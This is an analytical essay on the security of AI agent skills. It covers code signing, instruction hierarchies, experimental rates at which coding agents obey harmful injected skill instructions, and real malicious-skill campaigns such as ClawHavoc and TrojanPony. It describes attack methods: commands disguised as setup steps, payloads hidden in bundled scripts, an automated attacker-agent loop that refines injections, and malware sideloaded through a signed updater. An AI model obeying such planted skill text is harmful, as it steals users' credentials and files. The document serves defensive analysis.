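What a skill does also depends on the agent's permissions. The last step of SKILL.md might be to clear the working folder. An agent that can write only to a scratch copy of the invoices would delete that copy, but one that can write to the originals would delete them. The user or the user's employer sets these permissions long after the signing, so the publisher doesn't choose the outcome and often can't know what it will be for a given user.

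### A different model reading the same words

Programmers met a version of this last problem decades before language models. It arose with compilers, the programs that turn source code into binaries. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, describes how to hide a backdoor in that step:

1. Change the compiler so that whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a second password known to the attacker.
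2. Change it again, so that whenever it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both changes to that version.
3. Compile the compiler once with these changes, and then delete them from its source code.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, and anyone could read or sign it. But every login program this compiler builds accepts the attacker's password, and every new compiler it builds has the same defect. Thompson concluded that inspecting source code, however carefully, can't protect people from untrusted code.

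In an agent, the model turns text into commands, as a compiler does. Someone could tamper with a model too, but two models can read the same words differently even if nobody has tampered with either. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) took 471 real shell commands that could do damage and had six language models disguise each one as a routine setup step, producing 2,826 malicious skills. When they tested these skills on two coding agents, Gemini CLI tried to carry out the hidden command in about 96% of runs, and Qwen Code in 72% to 74%. For commands that send data out of the computer, the rates were 95.5% for Gemini CLI and 38.5% for Qwen Code.

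The two agents differ in their software as well as their models, so the model may not explain the whole gap. The Qwen figure is also less reliable, because the three language models that judged each run agreed with one another on Qwen's runs no more than expected by chance. The final labels did, however, match those of human graders well. Agents held back because they recognised a danger in only 2% of all runs. More often, they overlooked the step or mentioned it without running it. An agent that avoids an attack by skipping a line could just as easily skip an important line in an honest skill.

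*Skill-Inject* (2026) found a similar spread early in the year. When the researchers inserted extra instructions into skills, models carried them out at rates from 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 79% (Gemini 3 Flash). All these models now have successors, which may do better, but the spread between models is more likely to last than any individual rate.

Models from a single company can differ just as sharply. In another part of their study, Wang and colleagues asked three Claude models to download a script and run it, testing each model three times with each of the same three pairs of skills installed. Haiku 4.5 issued the commands for both steps all nine times, and Sonnet 4.6 refused all nine times. Opus 4.7 issued only the download command eight times and refused once, so one of the three pairs must have led to both outcomes, which shows the randomness in $F$ when every argument is held fixed.

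A publisher who tests invoice-report on one model therefore has evidence only of how the skill behaves on that model. The user may run it on a different model, or the vendor may replace the model while keeping the product name. Neither requires a new signature.

### What Rice's theorem does and doesn't rule out

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether it has that property. People often cite the theorem to argue that nobody could ever verify what software will do, but it doesn't rule out verifying a particular skill's behaviour.

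No checker can correctly determine, for every script, whether it would upload the invoices. Suppose one could. For any program $P$, we could write a script that first runs $P$ to the end with the network switched off, and then uploads the invoices. The script uploads them if and only if $P$ finishes. The checker could therefore determine, for every program, whether it finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

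The theorem concerns a checker that handles every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. Useful checkers give up one of these properties. A checker may answer "don't know", and a cautious user can treat that as a failed check. An analyst can also settle the matter for one program. If build_report.py is forty lines that read a table and write another, with no network code and no calls to other programs, the analyst can establish that it doesn't upload anything, as long as the modules it imports are the ones they read. A user can also limit a program's effects without analysing it. If the operating system cuts the script off from the network, the script can't upload the invoices, whatever code it contains.

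For the prose in SKILL.md, the main obstacle to prediction is practical. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out predicting the output of a model with fixed weights, since the model does a finite amount of arithmetic for each word it produces. But there are far too many possible requests, linked pages and companion skills to try them all, and nobody has a dependable way to predict an agent's tool calls from its weights. Testing can still find a great deal, but it covers only the cases somebody thought of and the time somebody allowed. The SolarWinds code, which stayed inactive for two weeks, would have passed a one-week trial.

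Even if Rice's theorem were false and a perfect checker existed, a valid signature would not show what a skill will do, because $V$ only compares files with a signed list.

### Whether accountability fills the gap

Signatures may still be worth having for their effect on publishers. Users can find out who signed a harmful skill, and that may deter people from publishing one. Thompson's lecture offers some support, since its subtitle suggests that it may matter more "to trust the people who wrote the software" than to trust a statement about the code. Metere's scheme for grading skills also has a level based on the signer's professional reputation.

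The argument that publishers have too much to lose to ship a malicious skill is strongest for a company like NVIDIA, which has customers and a legal address, and would lose far more from a scandal than it could gain from stolen invoices. A company that installs skills only from firms it has contracts with can reasonably rely on this deterrent. It needs the signature to do so, because without one the publisher could deny having released the files.

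The argument mostly fails for an unknown publisher, because somebody caught under one name can create a new key for free and start again under another. Even using a real name may not deter a publisher. Koi describes the developer of postmark-mcp as a software engineer from Paris who published under his own name and had a profile full of legitimate projects. Using his name gave Koi a way to contact him, but it evidently didn't deter him. He didn't reply to Koi, and he deleted the package from npm, but the copies already on users' machines kept working.

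Accountability also deters only people who intend harm and fear being caught. Someone who signs with a stolen key leaves the blame with the key's owner. SolarWinds was a known company with a reputation to protect, but it signed the attackers' code because it didn't know the code was there. A publisher that cares about its reputation will probably test more carefully, which should reduce mistakes, but users can't tell from the signature how much the publisher tested or on which models.

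Linked content weakens the argument even for known publishers. A dishonest publisher could put harmful instructions on the linked page for a day, restore the old page, and then offer the signed folder as proof that the skill was harmless. To show otherwise, the user would need a record of what the agent fetched that day and what it did next.

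## How much authority a skill's text has over the agent

A harmful instruction in a skill does damage only if the agent follows it. Whether it does depends partly on the text's authority, meaning how much weight the agent gives the text when deciding whose instructions to follow. An agent that gave skills no authority would ignore useful instructions along with harmful ones.

### How models learn to rank instructions

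A language model receives the vendor's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one long text. The software around the model divides this text into messages and labels each with a role, such as system, developer, user or tool. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public description of how OpenAI wants its models to behave, uses these roles to settle conflicts. It ranks instructions in this order, which OpenAI calls the chain of command:

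1. Root: rules in the Model Spec that nobody can override.
2. System: rules that OpenAI sets and can vary from product to product.
3. Developer: instructions from whoever built the application.
4. User: instructions from the person using it.
5. Guideline: defaults that give way to hints in the context.
6. No authority: tool results, attached files and quoted text.

Suppose a developer sets up a maths tutor that may only give hints, and a pupil tells it to ignore that rule and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints, because the developer outranks the user.

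Models learn such rankings in training, from examples in which instructions conflict. One method, Meta SecAlign, trains a model to prefer replies that ignore any instruction in the part of the input marked as data. A trained model has a strong tendency to follow the ranking, but this is a weaker safeguard than a file permission, which the operating system enforces every time.

This training suits web pages and emails, because a user who wants an article summarised doesn't need the agent to obey the article. A skill fits the ranking badly because the user chose to install it, a stranger wrote it, and the agent has to follow it for it to be useful. David Schmotz and colleagues point out in *Skill-Inject* that the usual defences look for instructions in places that should contain only data, which doesn't help with a file made up of instructions. Stricter defences settle the agent's plan from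 the user's request before the agent reads anything else, but they have trouble too, because people install skills to supply the plan.

A skill's text also reaches the model in more than one place. The description sits in the system prompt, next to the vendor's or developer's instructions. If the agent later opens SKILL.md with a file-reading tool, the skill's instructions arrive as a tool result, which has no authority by default. So a stranger's one-sentence description can occupy a position with more authority than the procedure the user wanted the agent to follow.

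### The laboratories' published rules

OpenAI lets people give authority to text in files, even without saying so explicitly. When a user asks a coding assistant to add a feature, OpenAI expects the assistant to follow the project's AGENTS and README files, where developers leave instructions for agents and for each other. Installing a skill seems to delegate authority in a similar way.

The borrowed authority has limits. The model should ignore instructions clearly unrelated to the task, and follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise it should make its best guess and prominently tell the user what it assumed. Trust also depends on where the text is located. An AGENTS.md file in the current project deserves more trust than a stray text file in the downloads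 folder, and a random web page deserves none.

One of OpenAI's examples resembles the swapped web pages in the previous section. A user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to tell readers to disable two-factor authentication. The user did delegate authority to that page, but OpenAI still wants the model to stop and ask, because no sensible IT department would want two-factor authentication disabled. This works when the bad step is this blatant, but a request to upload invoices "for a formatting check" would be harder to catch.

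OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as a reorganisation around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The new version lists manipulation by third parties as a separate risk. It also moves the rule about controlling side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets that change, but it may make little practical difference because users could already permit a great deal.

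Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training. It lists three "principals" whom Claude is there to help: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. The author of a downloaded skill is none of these, so any authority the skill has must come from the operator or user who installed it. In practice, the skill may get more authority than they meant to give it. Li and colleagues conclude that installing a skill once gives its instructions operator-level authority, without the confirmation of each action that software using MCP may require.

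The agents also differ in how a skill is activated. According to *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026), a Codex user can pick a skill from a menu or type its name. In Claude Code, the model can propose a skill whose description seems to fit, and a developer can preload named skills into a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job. A user who types a skill's name has clearly asked for its guidance, but one whose agent chose it from forty installed skills may not know it is in use. *Harnessing Agent Skills* recommends keeping a skill's text separate from the power to act, so that the skill can describe the access it needs but the agent's settings determine whether it gets that access. Claude Code's subagents allow this because their tool permissions are configured separately.

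### What it can mean to trust a skill

Trusting invoice-report, the example skill from earlier sections, can mean believing that the company that wrote it is honest and competent. It can also mean being willing to let the skill guide the agent through one job, this month's invoice report, or to let the agent do anything the text calls for, including deleting files and sending email.

A user's trust in a skill's author can differ from the authority they give the skill. They can reasonably let a skill by an unknown author guide a job on copies of a few unimportant files, with the network switched off. Even if they trust an author completely, they can reasonably refuse to let the skill send email, because honest authors make mistakes and can't foresee what else is on the user's computer.

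A marketplace might award a "verified" badge after confirming who the publisher is, the kind of check eudaemon_0 wanted from Moltbook. The badge helps only with trust in the author, and even there it establishes only a name. The marketplace hasn't examined whether the instructions suit the user's job, and it can't know which actions this user would allow.

Metere uses "verification" differently, to mean a separate checking process that the skill itself must pass. The software treats every skill as untrusted code until it passes, whatever its signature or marketplace. A person has to approve actions only for skills that haven't passed. Both uses of the word are defensible, but a user who sees "verified" next to a skill can't tell which one the marketplace means.

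### Whether a label changes what an agent accepts

A badge on a website can influence the person choosing a skill. It affects the agent only if the agent's software acts on it or the model reads it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found eight designs in academic papers in which people label data, tools or other agents by how far they trust them, and the software uses those labels to control later decisions. It found no such designs in the production systems it surveyed.

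*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) offers some evidence about models that read such labels, although it tested messages between agents, not badges on skills. The researchers gave a model the same claim in two versions of a task, one where it was true and one where it was false, and the model couldn't see which version it had. They counted how often the model chose a protected action based on the claim.

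In a study with 24 tasks, models chose the protected action more often when told that the sender was authenticated and had delegated authority. When this claim was false, Claude chose the action 33 to 42 percentage points more often, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 33 to 38 points more often. The increases were about the same when the claim was true, so the claim made the models more compliant but no better at telling true claims from false ones. Because the claim combined identity with authority, the study can't show which one had the effect.

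A second experiment, with 60 tasks and three models, tested provenance cues on their own, with mixed results. When the claims were false, Claude never chose the action and Llama chose it 98.3% of the time, whether the message carried one of these cues or was unsigned. Nemotron chose it 50% of the time when the message was unsigned and never when it carried the cue. But the cue also made Nemotron 57 percentage points less likely to act on true claims, so the drop doesn't show better judgement.

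A developer who adds the word "verified" to an agent's context therefore shouldn't expect the agent to make better decisions, and some models may become more obedient. The experiments tested only models, not how human users respond to a badge.

### How often agents follow harmful skill text

*Skill-Inject* inserted harmful instructions into 23 skills. Thirty were obviously harmful, such as deleting the whole file system or encrypting the user's files for ransom. Another 41 were "contextual", meaning acceptable in some settings and harmful in others. Combining the instructions with ordinary tasks produced 202 test cases. The paper ran these on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each in its own company's coding agent.

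No user would want the obviously harmful instructions carried out, so the ideal rate for them is zero:

| Model | Obviously harmful instructions carried out |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% |

Neither a model's size nor its general ability predicted its resistance well. Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, did best, and the coding version of GPT-5.2 did much worse than the general one.

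The contextual instructions are harder to interpret. As the previous section reported, models carried out between 41% and 79% of them, but some of those may not be failures. An instruction to copy each document to a server could be theft or an ordinary company backup. The researchers therefore added a rule to the system prompt that either forbade the action or authorised it. They also tested whether an extra sentence in the skill's description would help the attacker. The averages below are for GPT-5.2-Codex, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini:

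| Rule in the system prompt | Carried out, with text added to the instructions only | Carried out, with text added to the description too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Action forbidden | 26.1% | 43.7% |
| Action authorised | 43.1% | 50.1% |

Forbidding the action made the agents less likely to carry it out, but they still did so about a quarter of the time. Authorising it made them slightly less likely to do it than having no rule at all. The rates for forbidden and authorised actions were only 17 percentage points apart, when ideally they would be 0% and 100%. The models were bad at working out what the user's organisation had permitted. They took forbidden actions and failed to take authorised ones, so excessive obedience alone doesn't explain the results.

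The extra sentence in the description cancelled most of the benefit of forbidding the action. This may be because the description is in the system prompt, which the model reads before the user's task, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of position from the effect of repeating the message.

Moving the harmful part into a bundled script also raised the attacker's success rate, from 53.8% to 71.8% for contextual instructions and from 53.7% to 62.8% for obvious ones, often because the agent ran the script without reading it. Trying several positions in the file helped too. GPT-5.2 carried out 38.9% of the obvious instructions in at least one of five positions, compared with 18.3% in single runs, although the two figures come from somewhat different sets of attacks. Changing the user's task made no statistically significant difference.

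Malicious skills that attackers had actually published were less effective in another test. *SkillJect* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected such skills from public sources and ran them on four agents. The agents refused or ignored most of the malicious instructions because some were too openly harmful and others had too little to do with the skill's normal work.

Jia and colleagues then automated the attacker's work. One agent puts a harmful operation in a skill's helper script and writes instructions that present the script as ordinary preparation. A second agent uses the skill on a task. A third checks the record of its actions, and if the attack failed, the first agent rewrites the instructions and tries again. This worked substantially better than inserting a harmful instruction directly, and better than earlier handmade attacks. An attacker can do all of this on their own computer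 before publishing the skill, so the failure rate of carelessly written skills is a poor guide to what a patient attacker could achieve. The very high rates that Yang, Fu and colleagues measured also came from commands disguised as routine setup steps.

All the models in *Skill-Inject* date from late 2025 or earlier, and newer ones resist some attacks very well. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures from 7 October 2026. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on its ranking of instructions and 97.13% of indirect attacks, which arrive through outside content. If each attempt independently had the remaining 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 24 attempts.

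That score doesn't carry over to skills. A model can do well against indirect attacks by ignoring all instructions in outside content, but a model that ignored 97% of a skill's instructions would be useless. GPT-6 Sol may well be harder to mislead with a skill than its predecessors, but a test of skill text would have to count the legitimate steps it follows as well as the harmful ones it refuses.

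### Limiting a skill's authority to its task

One proposed remedy is to give a skill's text authority only within its stated task. The instructions in invoice-report could then direct the agent to read the invoices, run the script, open the style guide and write the report. An instruction to look up saved passwords would have no authority, however the author phrased it. *Skill-Inject* recommends a similar approach, in which skill files are untrusted by default, each skill gets the least access it needs, and any action with outside effects first requires authorisation that takes the context into account. *SkillGuard* (2026) would put the limits in a manifest of capabilities precise enough for the agent's software to enforce.

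The task has to be defined, and the obvious source is the skill's description, which the skill's author writes. A dishonest author could describe invoice-report as a tool for "preparing, archiving and sharing" invoices to justify an upload. *SkillScope* (2026) instead judges a skill's privileges against the current request, since access that one request needs may be excessive for another. *FORTIS* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of excessive access. It covers email, online shopping and file handling, with 20 skills in each. The skills and tools span five levels of power, from viewing to bulk changes and administration. The levels deliberately overlap, so an agent can often do a small job with a far more powerful tool than it needs.

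The user's request is a safer starting point than the description, but it leaves out a lot. A user who asks the agent to "Make the July invoice report" doesn't mention a script or a style guide, having installed the skill to avoid spelling out such steps. An agent that allows only what the request clearly implies will block legitimate steps, while one that allows anything that could plausibly belong to the job will let in harmful steps that an attacker has made to look plausible.

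Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, give an example. A skill for editing presentations has the agent save the finished file and then run a backup script. In the instructions, the backup looks like a normal last step. The script sends the presentation to a server chosen by the attacker. The code alone doesn't settle the matter either, because many legitimate skills upload files, and a rule against all uploads would block those too. (The server's address contains the name "skillject", so this specimen probably came from researchers and not from thieves.)

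Limiting which files and network addresses the agent can use would work better here than judging what seems to belong to the task. Editing a local presentation needs no network access, so blocking that access would stop the upload however reasonable the backup sounded. The invoice-report skill needs the network only to reach the style guide, so the user could allow just that address. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) recommends manually checking a third-party skill's instructions, scripts, reference files and web addresses against its stated purpose before using it.

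For some steps, even a precise list isn't enough. *Skill-Inject* gives the example of an instruction to share a summary with the team, which is fine for internal documentation but leaks secrets if the agent has been working with passwords. The paper draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by who shares what with whom, and under what conditions. To apply it, an agent would need to know which documents are confidential and who may see them. An organisation can put this information in the system prompt, but the models in the experiment followed such rules only part of the time, which is a reason to enforce the most important limits outside the model.

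A skill can also do harm while staying within its task. Of the 76 attacks that *Skill-Inject* sorts by type, 19 aimed to bias or manipulate the agent's output. If invoice-report contained an instruction to leave one customer's overdue invoices out of the summary, the agent would open the same files, run the same script and contact the same address as it would for an accurate report, and only the report would be wrong.

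## What malicious skills have done in public marketplaces

On 5 February 2026, two security companies published counts of the malicious skills they had found on ClawHub. Snyk (2026) had confirmed 76, and Antiy's *ClawHavoc* reported 1,184. Both counts can be right because the companies counted different things.

Nearly all the published figures come from companies that sell protection against malicious skills. Koi (2026), Snyk and Antiy each recommend their own products in the posts that report their figures. That doesn't make their numbers wrong, but it is a good reason to check what each company examined and what it called malicious.

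### An early survey of weaknesses

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (January 2026), one of the first large surveys, looked mainly for vulnerabilities. It collected 42,447 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com and analysed the 31,132 that remained after deduplication and filtering. Software that combined fixed rules with a language model found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the analysed skills.

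A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use. If build_report.py, the script in the invoice-report example, saved the user's accounting password in a file that other programs could read, the skill would be vulnerable even though its author meant no harm. A malicious skill is one whose author does mean harm. The 26.1% figure covers vulnerabilities, so it doesn't measure how many skills are malicious. The survey's closest figure for that is 5.2%, the share of skills with high-severity patterns that, in the researchers' view, strongly suggested malicious intent, though such patterns don't prove what an author meant to do.

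Only 11.5% of the skills in the survey included scripts. The rest were just instructions and reference text, so a malicious skill without scripts would not have looked unusual.

### ClawHavoc

Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and reported on 1 February that 341 were malicious. The post is narrated by an OpenClaw bot called Alex, but a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding. Of the 341 skills, 335 used nearly identical tactics, and Koi named that campaign ClawHavoc. It worked like this:

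1. The attacker published a skill with an appealing purpose, such as tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarising YouTube videos. The documentation looked professional.
2. A section headed "Prerequisites" stated that the skill needed a helper program.
3. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive, with the password supplied. Antivirus programs can't look inside such an archive. Mac users got a command to paste into the terminal, which downloaded a program from the attacker's server.
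4. The program stole from the computer. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, chat logs and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

This method is much cruder than the disguised instructions that researchers have tested on agents. The attacker doesn't have to confuse the model, since either the user or the agent can follow a list of prerequisites. The attackers mainly wanted money, and 111 of the skills posed as cryptocurrency tools. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's own command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped it.

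The six skills outside the campaign were more varied. Two were search tools for the betting site Polymarket. They appeared to work, but a line hidden among hundreds of lines of ordinary code gave the attacker control of the computer. It ran when the user searched, so someone who inspected only the installation steps would have missed it. Three others told users to install a fake authentication program. The last seems to be the weather skill that Rufio's scan found stealing API keys in January.

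Antiy, a Chinese antivirus company, searched ClawHub's history, including packages the marketplace had already removed, and found 1,184 malicious packages from only 12 accounts. One account uploaded 677 of them and another 390, together 90% of the total. On 31 January alone, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills. Publishing on ClawHub required only a GitHub account that was at least a week old.

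Sixty packages from one of the smaller accounts were still online when Antiy reported, with 14,285 downloads between them. A download doesn't show that anyone followed the instructions, and Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, warn that publishers can inflate download figures.

By 16 February Koi had raised its count of malicious skills to 824, while ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The count had more than doubled, but malicious skills' share of the marketplace had fallen from about 12% to under 8%. The new ones included fake tools for scanning skills for malware.

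### Snyk's 76 and its 1,467

Snyk's study confirmed 76 malicious payloads, according to the table in the post announcing it. A payload is the part of an attack that does the damage. The post's headline mentions "1467 Malicious Payloads", but 1,467 is the number of skills with a security issue of any kind.

In a technical report, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk describe running a scanner over 3,984 skills. The scanner found issues in 1,467 of them (36.8%), and 534 had at least one critical issue, meaning malicious code, a suspicious download or a prompt injection. The researchers then read some of the flagged skills themselves and confirmed 76 as malicious.

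Many of the lesser issues are ordinary features. The scanner flagged 17.7% of ClawHub skills for fetching content from outside parties and 8.7% for having direct access to money, for instance through a trading platform. The invoice-report skill would probably have been among the 1,467, because it opens an online style guide. Opening the guide is a real risk, but it does not make the skill malicious.

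The headline also wrongly reports prompt injection in 36% of skills. The scanner found it in 2.6% of the skills on ClawHub, and 36% is again the share with any issue. Further down, the post states that 10.9% of ClawHub skills had passwords or keys written into them. The technical report gives 0.7% for that and 10.9% for suspicious downloads, so somebody may have copied the wrong row.

Snyk's figure of 76 is a minimum because its researchers did not have time to read every skill the scanner had flagged. Koi's 341 lies between Snyk's 76 confirmed cases and its 534 critical ones, roughly as one would expect if Snyk had checked only some of them. The 76 also include copies, because Snyk counted a skill twice if an attacker published it under two names.

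Of the eight confirmed cases still on ClawHub when the report came out, two inserted hidden characters into everything the agent wrote and tried to persuade it to ignore its safety rules. Neither stole anything or did anything else malicious in the usual sense.

### Later counts, and why they differ

Some later studies also separated harmful intent from poor workmanship. Lakera's *The Agent Skill Ecosystem* collected 4,310 skills, examined 221 in depth, and reported confirmed malware campaigns separately from "widespread insecure engineering practices". In March, *Anatomy of a Deception* (Cohen, 2026) described a ClawHub skill that researchers at the software company JFrog had investigated. The skill was a dropper, a program that installs other malware, and had been added to the marketplace 19 days earlier.

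At the end of May, *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, published ClawHub's own verdicts on the latest versions of 67,453 skills. The marketplace had rated 206 of them (0.3%) malicious and 25,504 (37.8%) suspicious. Language models produced these verdicts, and the paper warns against treating them as established fact or as an estimate of how common malicious skills are. Unlike a security company, a marketplace benefits from a low number.

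ClawHub's "suspicious" label means that someone should review the skill before trusting it. One skill with this label, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer, controls Roku television devices. It does what it should, but it can also take commands through the messaging service Telegram, without clear disclosure or proper limits on who can send them. ClawHub's "malicious" label also covers more than theft. It includes a browser tool that openly promotes ways around the tests websites use to keep bots out. That tool may well be a nuisance to websites, but it needn't harm the person who installs it.

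In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported on a campaign that the security company Zenity had found. The attackers cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had reached 1.7 million downloads. That figure isn't a count of victims, and some of the downloads may have happened before the harmful code was added.

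*Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered a report by the security company Acronis in November. As the headline describes it, the count includes only skills that delivered malware, so it excludes those that only send away an API key.

| Date | Source | What it covered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills from two sites | Skills with a vulnerability | 26.1% |
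| 1 February | Koi | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | Malicious skills, each validated by a researcher | 341 |
| 5 February | Antiy | ClawHub's history, with removed packages | Malicious packages | 1,184 |
| 5 February | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | 76 |
| 16 February | Koi | ClawHub, by then over 10,700 skills | Malicious skills | 824 |
| 31 May | Koc and colleagues | Latest versions of 67,453 ClawHub skills | Automated verdict of "malicious" | 206 |
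| November | Pogorelec, on Acronis | OpenClaw skills | Malicious skills that delivered malware | Over 575 |

The figures in the last column can't be read as a trend because they were counted differently. ClawHub's 206 is lower than Koi's 824 partly because marketplaces delete the malicious skills they learn about, so a snapshot of the site omits them. Antiy's total is high because it includes deleted skills. Snyk counted a skill once however many versions it had, whereas Antiy counted packages.

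The best single figure for a user deciding whether to install an unfamiliar skill is probably the share of skills on the site at that moment that would harm them. If Koi is right, that share was roughly one in eight on ClawHub at the start of February. It has probably been far lower since. The risk also depends heavily on what the user searches for. A search for cryptocurrency tools in early February would have returned many more malicious skills than a search for help with invoices.

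### TrojanPony

Most of these campaigns involved no digital signature, but TrojanPony involved a valid one. The security company AIR disclosed the campaign on 26 November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes AIR's findings in detail.

Since July, an attacker had been publishing supposedly improved copies of popular skills and plugins for coding agents on GitHub, including a copy of a skill called ponytail. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that the copies worked like the originals apart from the hidden malware, so a user who tried one would have seen it work as expected.

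Each copy also contained the genuine updater for Notepad++, a popular text editor, under a different name. One fake skill ran the updater during installation, and another ran it every time the user called on the skill. The updater loaded a library, a file of code that programs can share, from its own folder, where the attacker had put a malicious one. This library set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore certain folders and then installed MopsStealer, a trojan that posed as part of Windows. MopsStealer survived restarts and downloaded further modules, one of which stole credentials.

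A signature check on the updater would have correctly passed, because the Notepad++ developers had signed it and the attacker had changed only its name. But their signature didn't cover the library next to it. The csv.py attack described earlier exploits the same weakness, in which a trusted program loads an untrusted file from its own folder.

A signature of the kind NVIDIA uses covers every file in a folder, so it would have covered the fake skill's malicious library too. But the attacker had put the folder together and could have signed it with their own key, and the check would then have passed. If the original author signed their work, a user who required that author's signature would have seen the check fail. Even this protection is weaker when a copy is described as "improved", because programmers often publish improved versions of each other's open-source work, and a user who chose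 one would expect a different signer.

GitHub lets anyone fork a repository, which means copying it to their own account. The attacker's account has since disappeared, but AIR counted 413 forks that still contained the malware. If the attacker had signed the skill, the signature would still be valid in every complete copy. Signing could have helped after the discovery. If the marketplaces had revoked the attacker's key, every copy with that signature would have failed verification at once for users whose software checked for revoked keys. Whoever controlled a fork could have avoided this by signing it again with a new key.

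The attacker also used a stolen access token to add the malware to 20 genuine repositories belonging to one developer. One had 3,300 stars, which GitHub users use to bookmark projects they like. In these repositories the attacker also added an automated job that sent the project's stored secrets to a Telegram chat.

Whether a signature check would have detected the altered files depends on where the developer kept the signing key. If the key was on a computer that the token didn't give access to, the attacker could not have signed the files, and the check would have failed. But some projects sign automatically on GitHub, where an attacker who can add automated jobs to a repository may be able to have one sign the malware in the project's name. A careful verifier could still notice that an unfamiliar job had made the signature, unless the attacker had changed the usual job instead of adding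 one.

The other repositories weren't skills. OchtendKrant's *A counterfeit Claude Code skill behaves like the original* (2026), a news summary compiled by an AI model, lists 50 bot-made forks of a fake PC version of the game GTA VI and three fake AI apps. A user who required a signature from the game's publisher would have rejected the fake game, but someone downloading an unknown AI app wouldn't have known whose signature to expect.

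AIR's total of 487 repositories (the groups in the summary add up to 486) therefore consists mostly of copies. Nobody knows how many people ran the code. OchtendKrant reports that five of the attacker's repositories had reached GitHub's lists of trending projects, with 2,482 stars between them, and that AIR suspects the attacker bought the stars. These figures all come from AIR, which sells a managed marketplace for skills. But Zahn reports that the fake ponytail copy was still on skills.sh on 29 November, where it had passed three security scans.

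### What mandatory signing would have changed

At the end of May, Koc and colleagues still described signing as a proposed step in ClawHub's checks. If every marketplace had refused unsigned skills from the start, and every agent had checked the signature before loading a skill, the cases would divide roughly as follows.

| Case | Effect of mandatory signing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc skills under invented names | Untouched, or slowed if publishers had to prove who they were | The attacker would have signed them, and users expected no particular publisher |
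| ClawHavoc imitations of ClawHub's own tool | Stopped for users who required ClawHub's signature | The attacker didn't have ClawHub's key |
| Search tools with a hidden backdoor | Untouched | The signature would have covered the backdoor too |
| Zenity's cloned skills | Slowed at the start, untouched afterwards | A clone has a different signer from the original, but the harmful update has the same signer as the clone |
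| TrojanPony's "improved" copies | Slowed | Users might have accepted a new signer for an improved version |
| TrojanPony's 20 altered repositories | Stopped if the key was out of the attacker's reach | The stolen token would not have been enough to sign |
| AIR's June experiment with a swapped web page | Untouched | The page was outside the signed folder |
| Vulnerable skills, and the Roku controller | Untouched | Honest authors sign their mistakes along with everything else |

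In most of these cases, the attackers published the skills themselves. Requiring publishers to sign would delay such attackers only by the few seconds it takes to create a key.

Checking publishers' identities would make such a campaign harder, but perhaps not hard enough to prevent it. Two accounts uploaded 90% of the malicious packages Antiy found, so an attacker with two false or stolen identities could have run most of the campaign. A daily limit on how many skills a new account may publish would have been a greater obstacle, and it requires no cryptography. The most active account uploaded 354 malicious skills on 31 January, far more than an honest newcomer is likely to need.

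Signing also does little to help a marketplace clean up its own site. ClawHub already knew which account had uploaded each skill and could remove all 677 packages from the worst account at once. A signature is more useful once a skill has been copied outside the marketplace, as with the TrojanPony forks, because it stays with the copy when the original account no longer matters.

In each case that mandatory signing would have stopped, the attacker impersonated a publisher or changed that publisher's files, and the user could have known whose signature to expect.

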